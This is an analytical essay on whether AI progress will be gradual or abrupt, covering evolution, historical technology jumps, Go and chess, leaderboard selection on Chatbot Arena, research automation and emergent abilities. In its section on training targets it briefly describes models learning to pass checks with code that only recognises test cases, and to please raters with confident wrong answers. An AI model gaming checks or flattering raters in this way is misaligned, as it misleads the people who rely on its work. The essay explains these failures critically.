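Yudkowsky accepts that selection wasn't aiming for general ability, and that progress might look somewhat different when people are. But he argues that the leap is still evidence about which designs are possible. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting other people, yet similar brains could later master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear plant. Selection can't have added these abilities one at a time, because none of our ancestors needed them, so he thinks a small change in design can bring general ability. He complains that Christiano only gives a reason why AI might be different, then assumes smooth progress as the default.

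Christiano replies that the more likely his own explanation is, the less we can learn from the human case. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that intelligence naturally comes in jumps, and that if it does, a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans was certain to appear. Suppose we also think that if it doesn't, there was a 50% chance that a change in selection would produce the gap anyway. Seeing the gap then doubles the odds in favour of jumps, which raises their probability from 20% to 33%. If we thought such a change in selection had only a 10% chance, the probability would rise to 71%. Evolution is therefore strong evidence of jumps only to someone who already finds Christiano's explanation unlikely, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely it was.

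Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks we can explain the human leap without any jump in the abilities of individual brains. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of what they learn dies with them. Pope roughly assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genes once. Once humans could teach their children, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes even if it preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned. In Pope's account, brains had improved steadily for a long time, but the improvement didn't matter much until culture let people pass on what they learned.

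AI developers waste far less learning than this. An equivalent process would train millions of small models, delete what each had learned, and keep only a slightly better design for the next batch. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large model. They train each new model largely from scratch, but reusing the old training would save them little because the new model uses so much more compute. If each model uses ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together used 11% as much as the newest.

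Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for instance if AI starts to contribute more to AI research than people do. But he thinks we should base that forecast on how AI development works, not on evolution.

Pope gives a good reason not to expect a leap in AI as large as the human one. But Ngo asked why other species never acquired culture, and Pope explains only why it made such a difference once humans had it. AI development could also have a different bottleneck that nobody has noticed, and removing it could have a sudden effect.

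The human leap is also a single case, and only a species that had made it could be here to discuss it. Ngo suggests that the first multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared, may be other examples of evolution making an important leap late. But these were changes in bodies, and are little evidence of how intelligence improves under deliberate selection. The human case shows that such a leap is possible, but not how likely AI developers are to make one.

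### Ten large jumps in technology

History offers more examples from technology than from evolution, and in technology people chose what to improve. AI Impacts collected examples of possible jumps from its own researchers, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which it offered rewards. It then looked for quantities with usable historical data. The study has 21 case studies and 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

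Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress, with 88 in all. Many of these depended on an unclear earlier trend. Only 14 were both robust and larger than a century of progress, and these came from ten events, because one event can affect several trends.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events and asks whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into raising them. She leaves the question open. The table sorts the events by whether several people or groups were competing to raise the quantity at the time. The sorting is this report's own, based mostly on Grace's short accounts, and some entries are debatable.

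| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years of progress | Was there competition to raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | about 350 | Yes: liners competed on speed, and pilots competed for a prize |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Yes: both superpowers were developing long-range missiles |
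| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit weight of explosive | about 7,000 | Yes: countries at war wanted more powerful weapons |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Yes: researchers were looking for better materials |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Partly: ships were getting faster, but few people backed a cable |
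| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Partly, for the same reason |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 | Partly: ships were growing, but there was little demand for one so large |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 | Unclear |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 | No: the German army wanted to shell Paris from a distance |
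| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of a structure | over 1,000 | No sign of it before this pyramid |

Several of these events fit Christiano's rule. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but the height was a side effect of its range. It carried a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests such a weapon may have been possible for some time without being worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. A builder willing to accept high costs and impracticality can make one feature jump without making the product much more useful.

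The Atlantic telegraph is harder to classify because whether its field was crowded depends on how the field is defined. There was plenty of competition in transatlantic communication, but in undersea cables one promoter, Cyrus West Field, seems to have led all five attempts. Whether the telegraph was a sudden jump also depends on the quantity measured. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

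### Jumps in spite of competition

Four of the ten jumps were in quantities that people were competing to raise, so competition alone doesn't prevent them. In three of the four, the technology had to cross a threshold before it was useful for its intended purpose.

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes had become much faster before any could fly that far. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had had enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Over the next 16 years aeroplanes gained speed much more quickly than ships did, but this didn't affect the crossing record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in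 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Missiles had a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start very fast to travel far. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing required about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aeroplanes. The first missile that could cross the Atlantic therefore had to beat the previous speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump.

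The third case is nuclear weapons, which need a critical mass of material. Other possible causes of the jump include the recent discovery of fission and a huge increase in spending. In a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant warns against attributing the suddenness entirely to the physics of a chain reaction, since large-scale production of uranium and plutonium was also part of the technology. Another replies that people can make any historical discontinuity disappear by choosing the period and measure to suit their argument.

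Christiano already makes an exception to his rule for thresholds, but this exception covers three of the four clearest cases of a jump under competition. Whether competition makes AI progress gradual may therefore depend more on whether AI has important thresholds than on how many companies are developing it.

Superconductors are a harder case for Ngo because their jump had no obvious threshold. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and since 1911 researchers had been finding ones that worked at higher temperatures. A respected theory from 1957 seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin, so physicists did not expect to find a whole family of better materials. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and a year later a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin. Ngo worries that AI researchers could overlook an important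 idea in a similar way.

A gradualist can point out that a weaker version came first. The 1986 ceramic was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and it set off the rapid search that led to the larger jump just one year later. If something similar happened with AI, developers might see a precursor and still have little time to prepare.

### Counting the trends that did not jump

The ten events can't test Christiano's rule by themselves, because we also need to know how often quantities under competition didn't jump. AI Impacts did not measure competition, but it separated mere features of a product, such as a ship's size, from quantities close to the product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a machine can clean in a day. People usually have more reason to compete on the main purpose.

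Counting discontinuities that weren't robust, the 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 each, and 11 had at least one larger than a century of progress. The six trends closest to a product's purpose averaged 0.3, and none had one that large. If the two kinds of trend were equally likely to have a jump that large, the chance of all 11 being product features would be less than 1%.

This is better evidence for Christiano than the list of ten events, but it is not as strong as that percentage suggests. The calculation treats the trends as independent, but several measure the same thing in slightly different ways. Four measure the height of structures, for example, and the same pyramid caused a jump in more than one. Some trends also cover thousands of years, so they had more time to jump. And six trends is a small number to base a general rule about technology on.

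Grace also found that jumps often come with a lasting change in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before its jump and 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The pattern has exceptions, since nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years. Grace says the pattern needs checking, but if it is real, a discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

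### Go and chess

The most relevant examples come from AI. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts described Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. Its completed case studies don't include Go, but they include chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings showed no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Progress was smooth enough that one 2008 program stands out despite being only four years ahead of the trend.

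Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over both games in 2021. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero was about six years ahead of the trend, and later raised this to about ten. The first estimate was lower partly because he measured strength in stones, the unit of handicap in Go, where a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. By Christiano's reckoning, an early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years before, which is close to the trend. AlphaZero then gained about another eight stones, and he arrived at six years after allowing for extra computing power.

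Yudkowsky worried that somebody had picked this measure after the fact because it made AlphaGo look predictable, and he asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but his estimate rose when he switched to Elo ratings. Whether AlphaGo fits the trend therefore depends on the unit, on how much of the gain came from hardware, and on whether we count the first version or the improved one.

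Christiano also asked Yudkowsky how he expected the graph for chess to look. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise a little faster around Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then level off, and then jump with DeepMind's programs. He added that he had no strong opinion, and that DeepMind had been aiming for a more general program rather than the strongest possible chess player.

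Chess and Go seem to support Christiano. People had worked hard on chess programs for decades and progress was smooth, while Go had received much less investment before its jump. But neural networks also had less to add in chess, because chess programs were already far better than any person when DeepMind arrived and the older methods suited chess better than Go. Christiano thought the last point on the chess graph came from an early version of the neural-network approach. If so, the graph would miss any larger gain that followed.

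The other AI trend in the study is image recognition. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known competition in 2012, convinced many researchers that deep learning worked. AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend, but that trend covers only two years of results, so AlexNet is weak evidence for either side.

### From past technologies to AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust discontinuity. AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps and describes its figures as a loose upper bound, so 32% is not the probability that AI will have a discontinuity.

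Nuño Sempere sought a fairer estimate from a separate list of 50 technologies, and judged that 12 of them had a big discontinuity. *a prior for technological discontinuities* assumes that about a third of these would turn out to be large and robust on closer study, which gives four out of 50, or 8%. It suggests that even this may be too high. Even if the 50 were a random sample and all four cases were correct, a sample this small would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

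The ten events in AI Impacts' study aren't ten independent tests either. Four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and a fifth, the ship *Great Eastern*, laid the second telegraph cable.

Even a reliable rate would only measure the share of technologies that jump at some point in their history, whereas Yudkowsky predicts a jump around the time AI reaches human-level ability. The rate therefore couldn't be used directly as a forecast for takeoff. Shah thinks this difference is one reason to start from a lower probability for AI, perhaps as low as 5%. He adds that researchers have worked on AI for about 60 years, so they may already have found many of the easy improvements.

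Christiano expects AI to develop like most other technologies, including computers, cars, aeroplanes and solar panels, while Yudkowsky thinks it will be unlike any of them. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, argues that nobody could have worked out the power of the first atomic bomb from the history of steam engines and telescopes without studying nuclear physics. He thinks forecasters should study how general intelligence works for the same reason. Shah accepts this argument for the bomb, because physicists knew before they built it that it relied on entirely new physics. He sees nothing comparable in AI unless general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do, which he doubts.

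Ngo objects on more practical grounds to comparing AI with most other technologies. The computing power available for AI has been growing exponentially, so he would rather compare AI with fields in which an important input was becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing. Most of the trends in AI Impacts' study don't come from such fields.

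## What AI developers optimise in practice

Christiano's rule applies only to what people are trying to increase, and he assumes that AI developers will try to increase usefulness. They can't do this directly, because training requires a score for everything a model writes and nobody can calculate how useful an answer will be. Managers who decide what to build next have a similar problem, though they can see what customers buy.

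### Three training targets

Developers train a modern language model in stages, with three main targets. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text by reading part of a document and assigning a probability to each word that might come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that follows. If that probability rises from 50% to 60%, the penalty falls by about 0.18, whether the word is the answer to a calculation or "the". Copying an author's mistakes also lowers the penalty. If most web pages answer a question wrongly, the model does better by predicting the wrong answer, even though users want the correct one.

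The second target is human preference. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they think is better. The developer trains a separate model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the predictor scores highly. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls this method key to training early AI assistants. Human preference is closer to usefulness than the first target because a person has looked at the answer. But the rater judges how good the answer seems at the time. Suppose one answer to a tax question is correct and cautious, while the other is confident, friendly and wrong. A rater who doesn't know tax law may well choose the second, and training will then favour confidence and friendliness over accuracy.

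The third target is answers that a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because no human rates the attempts, the model doesn't learn to please raters, and the program can check millions of attempts. However, training favours anything that passes the check. It rewards code that only recognises the test cases as much as code that works, and code that nobody could maintain as much as tidy code. It doesn't reward abilities that have no check. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify.

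Developers can bring these targets closer to what customers want. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the company trained its GPT-5.6 models for efficiency as well as success. If, for example, a model gained one point for a correct answer and lost a tenth of a point for every thousand words of reasoning, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with 5,000 words would average 0.3 points, while one that succeeded 75% of the time with 2,000 words would average 0.55. A customer who pays by the word would probably prefer the second model too.

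When a model's behaviour has no simple check, developers often have another AI system grade it against written principles. Pachocki says this works very well in the average case but can be brittle, because it relies on the situations that training covered.

So no developer trains directly on usefulness. The competition argument can still hold if companies notice when a training target has drifted from what people want, and correct it. Whether they do depends on what the companies are pursuing.

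### Sales and launch tables

Companies do pursue sales. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a cycle in which computing power supports research, research improves the products, and the products earn money for more computing power. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its revenue grew about tenfold from $2 billion. Christiano's argument depends on this cycle, in which each system helps to pay for the next. But this parallel growth doesn't show how much of the money for computing power came from customers, because investors also pay for data centres.

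Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a rough idea of how OpenAI divides its computing power. In 2025 about half went to research and development and half to running products for users. Research had a larger share in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that the computing power it received more than doubled in 2025. They put OpenAI's total capacity at the equivalent of 386,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

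Developers also compete on benchmarks. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists 39 results in eleven groups. Many of the tests imitate paid work, such as financial analysis and management consulting, and OpenAI stresses cost as well as scores. On a test of long professional tasks, it claims that its largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about a quarter of the estimated cost. OpenAI also reports some tests on which it lost, including SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, where Sol scored 64.6% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

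These tables suggest that developers want to look useful to paying customers, but a test of consulting is a proxy for consulting, and researchers have found serious faults in some coding benchmarks. It is also hard to know how far developers train towards the tests whose scores they publish. The newsletter Latent Space told its readers in 2026 to discount such scores because developers train towards all public benchmarks to some extent, which is a common suspicion rather than a measured result. The best evidence of developers working towards a score comes from a leaderboard, and it mostly concerns how they choose between finished models.

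### Choosing the best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site estimates a strength for each model from these votes. If two models have strengths a and b, the first should win with probability

a / (a + b)

The site converts strengths into points, so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

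In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a random sample of comparisons between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. Shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, it had 27 unreleased models on the site, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten. A developer could test all its variants in private, release the one it liked best, and leave the other scores unpublished.

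A developer that submits several models and reports only the best score selects partly for luck, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose it submits 27 identical models, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of ten points. The best score will then be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They submitted the same model under two names without telling the site, and it scored 1,069 points under one and 1,052 under the other. Four other models ranked between the two. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

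Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error of the two identical models overlap, so the gap between them is noise. This is true, but a developer can exploit that noise by submitting many variants.

How much a developer gains from testing several variants is less clear. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper gives the result as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears as visitors cast new votes.

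The gain from picking the best of several model variants depends heavily on how widely their scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires only 27. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's hidden models, so they couldn't check either figure.

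New votes remove the luck, but not any advantage the chosen model may have in pleasing Arena's visitors. Arena considers this good, because it thinks developers should learn which of their models people prefer. But choosing models this way favours usefulness only if Arena's visitors want what other users want. Singh and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. Visitors are often software developers, and they like puzzles. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limits questions to 12,000 characters, which excludes many long documents.

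Singh and colleagues then tested what a developer could gain by training on Arena conversations. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with a different share from Arena for each. The table shows how often each copy beat a similar Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and how it scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

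| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Wins more than doubled while academic knowledge stayed roughly the same. Arena pointed out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show that scores on the live site would rise as much. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the site's rankings, but by Goodhart's law, that correlation may weaken once developers train on this kind of question. The experiment also doesn't show that the gain was useless, since better answers to real people's questions have some value.

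Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since most of the people who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own site. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply ignored the point he found most interesting, that the site was encouraging developers to optimise for their scores. Arena later said that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

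### Whether customers correct the target

A company that chases scores might lose to one that builds better products. In an online exchange about a general version of this issue, Christiano argued that organisations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete the rest and come to control more resources, because such goals are easier to pursue. Ngo replied that this happens only when an organisation's success depends on people who look at the measurements instead of at reality. For example, a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that wants sustainable growth, and a firm that does anything to keep its customers this month may lose them in the long run. By the same reasoning, customers will abandon an AI system that merely scores well.

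Christiano answered that earning money and gaining users are easily measured goals too. Successful firms do well partly because their short-term measures are closely related to these longer-term goals. On this view, revenue and user numbers are better measures than a leaderboard score, but a company that pursues them is still optimising what it can measure.

Meta's experience with Llama 4 offers some support to Ngo. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, one of the models, Maverick, reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025. The score brought attention, but users were confused because they didn't find the model better than those ranked below it. Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one it released.

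They noticed because anyone can judge a chatbot in an afternoon, and a programmer finds out even sooner whether a bug fix works. A company that asks an AI system for a ten-year strategy may not know for ten years whether the strategy worked, and by then it will have bought several newer systems. Customers can therefore push developers towards usefulness much more effectively in work whose results are quick to judge, and developers often already have an automatic check for that work. Ngo's reply also covers only the systems customers use, while AI companies increasingly want systems for their own research.

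### Automating their own research

*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported in March that the company was refocusing its research on building such a system, a goal it called its "North Star" for the next few years. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached the earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

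Other companies have similar aims. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. Aims are easy to announce, so Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they use their computing power, how researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff.

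In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools for its own staff had risen 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. The announcement gives neither the starting share nor the final one, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. Outsiders can't work out the shares either, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists no available data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running models.

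OpenAI also reported that the amount of text its internal agents process had grown about 22-fold over the same period. If the two figures covered the same work, the computing power used per word would have risen at least fourfold, but the figures may cover different groups of staff. OpenAI warns that such numbers don't measure research progress.

OpenAI reports that before June 2026, AI agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours in total than the people did. By mid-August, it counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once. Nearly all such evidence comes from the companies themselves, including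 Anthropic's index of how much of its research is led by AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* cautions that the claim that 98% of OpenAI's employees use its coding agent comes from the company that sells the agent.

Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but says the company doesn't prioritise this because it considers automated AI research and automated safety work more urgent. The models have improved at mathematics anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, up from 72.5% for GPT-5.5. But a computer can check the answers to those problems, and mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

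### Has the target switched?

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's claim that evolution can easily shift from "not caring about X" to "caring about X", but that "nothing analogous will happen for AI projects". If he is wrong, an ability that developers have ignored could improve quickly once they want it, as culture did in our ancestors once evolution favoured it. The two obvious candidates for such a shift are training on problems whose answers can be checked and research automation.

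Checked-answer training changed what the training process favours. Pachocki traces OpenAI's confidence in the method to results in the middle of 2023. After that, training selected directly for skill at working through long problems, which had largely been a by-product of predicting text and satisfying raters. But Christiano was writing about what AI projects care about, and developers had for years wanted models that could do mathematics and write software. Checked-answer training gave them a better way to get those models. Christiano had also allowed for sudden changes of this kind within a single training run.

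His distinction is less reassuring than it seems, because a model learns from its training target, not its developer's intentions. If all the leading developers adopt the same new target within a year or two, an ability can improve rapidly across the field even though no developer's aims have changed.

Research automation is a better candidate for a change in what developers optimise. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort a year. It spends 80 on skills that only customers want, 15 on coding, which both customers and researchers want, and 5 on choosing good experiments, which only researchers want. It then decides to automate its research and shifts its effort to 40, 30 and 30 units respectively. If progress is proportional to effort, coding improves twice as fast as before and the choice of experiments six times as fast.

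No ability jumps on the day the developer switches targets. If the developer produces a new model every six months, the first model after the switch will be three years' worth of progress better at choosing experiments, which puts it two and a half years ahead of the old trend. If the developer produces one every two years, the first will be ten years ahead, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. A switch in target therefore looks more abrupt when models appear less often.

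Companies can also redirect their resources much faster than evolution can. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to OpenAI, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59% in the following week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI moved resources between models without changing its aims, but the shift shows that researchers can find a new use for their chips within days.

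The best reason to doubt that automating research is a real change of goal is that customers will pay for much of the same skill. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to write *kernels*, the code that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. Kernel writing is part of the company's index of progress towards self-improving AI, and Sol scored 61.1% on it, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also had Sol rewrite the kernels that run its products, which helped to cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. The index also tests debugging, which programmers will pay for. As long as automating research and selling products require the same abilities, a company that moves from one to the other hardly changes what it is optimising.

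Christiano might add that AI companies are customers too. He has named the research that technology companies pay for as a large market for AI, so he would count a good automated researcher as useful. This is reasonable, but if usefulness includes whatever a developer wants for itself, no change in what developers want could count as evidence against his view. A fairer test is whether developers give up things that outsiders would pay for. OpenAI's decision about mathematical research is one example, though probably a small one, since few customers need research-level mathematics. OpenAI has also kept its other two goals, which Pachocki lists as spreading the benefits of scientific and economic progress and giving everyone a personal AI.

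So far, the evidence for a switch is weakest for the abilities where a switch would matter most. Customers have little use for a system that can decide which training experiments to run, but such a system could contribute a great deal to self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI reports that high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents produce. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks of AI research mostly test software engineering, not how well a system thinks of ideas or chooses between them. Even a company that wants an automated researcher is therefore mostly optimising the parts of research that are easy to check, which is a form of what Ngo calls capabilities misspecification.

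That could change, because some research judgement can be checked with enough compute. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. A developer with enough chips could test thousands of pairs of ideas and train a model to predict the winners. It would then be optimising directly for an ability that had been largely a by-product, which is the kind of change Christiano said AI projects would not go through.

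## Why the same progress looks smooth on one measure and abrupt on another

An ability that developers had neglected may improve very quickly once they train for it directly, but whether this looks like a jump depends on the measure. This point first came up in a dispute about the size of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues surveyed tasks at which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right at its smaller sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear like this, nobody can tell from a small model which abilities a larger one will have.

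A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an answer that exactly matches the correct one, and the other only if the model prefers the correct option to all the others. Such scores, like success on a 50-step task, can stay near zero while a model gets steadily better at each part. When they measured how far GPT-3's answers to sums were from the correct digits, the improvement was smooth. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

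Small tests add to the effect. A model that gets 0.5% of sums right will get none right on a 100-question test about 61% of the time, so it will usually appear to have no ability.

### What remains of emergence

Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their average penalty for mispredicting text rather than by size. On several tests, the models did no better than chance until this penalty fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models from different random starting points. Some copies learned a task and others didn't, with few in between. The share that learned it changed gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough.

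Researchers can sometimes predict such a change. Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do the task without that training. In the best cases, the predictions held for models trained with up to four times as much compute. So some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, but they are fewer and more predictable than the 2022 survey suggested.

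All-or-nothing scores also measure something that customers care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is no use to an accountant. Developers report both these and partial-credit scores. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that its new Astra model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work that gives partial credit. On a legal test where one material error means a score of zero, OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often. The tests differ in other ways too, but we'd expect this pattern if a modest improvement at each step makes many more whole answers acceptable.

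An ability that appears abruptly as models get larger may still develop gradually over time. If success on a task rises from 10% to 90% as training compute grows tenfold, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the change takes about 20 months. Customers will see most of the stages in between if developers release models often.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks to cover a wider range. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

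score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores models have achieved. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

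Under this formula, steady progress can look sudden. If capability rises by 14 points a year, a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 takes about three years to go from 10% to 90%, while one with a slope of 0.5 takes less than eight months. Someone who follows only the second benchmark will see scores barely change, then jump, then barely change again, although capability rose at the same rate throughout.

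The size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and if it had chosen 100 and 200, progress of 14 points a year would become 70. This wouldn't affect a claim that progress had doubled in speed, because the earlier and later rates would both be five times as large. A nonlinear change of scale would. Suppose we replace each ECI score with a number that doubles every seven points. The models stay in the same order, and if we adjust the formula to match, it predicts the same benchmark results. But steady progress of 14 points a year would become a fourfold increase every year.

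The benchmark scores alone therefore can't tell us whether capability is growing in a straight line or exponentially. People who say that the ECI has accelerated are assuming that the formula above uses the natural scale. Statisticians make the same assumption when they score exams, and it is reasonable, but the benchmark scores can't confirm it.

### The speed-up of 2024

With that assumption, progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. By one common statistical criterion, the data favour two lines over one by 13.5 to 1.

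The date is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, 90% of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch AI also didn't test a smooth exponential curve, which might fit the 17 data points about as well as two straight lines that meet at the date.

The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the speed-up. In a later analysis of data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to other models. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, while the record for the others rose by 6.

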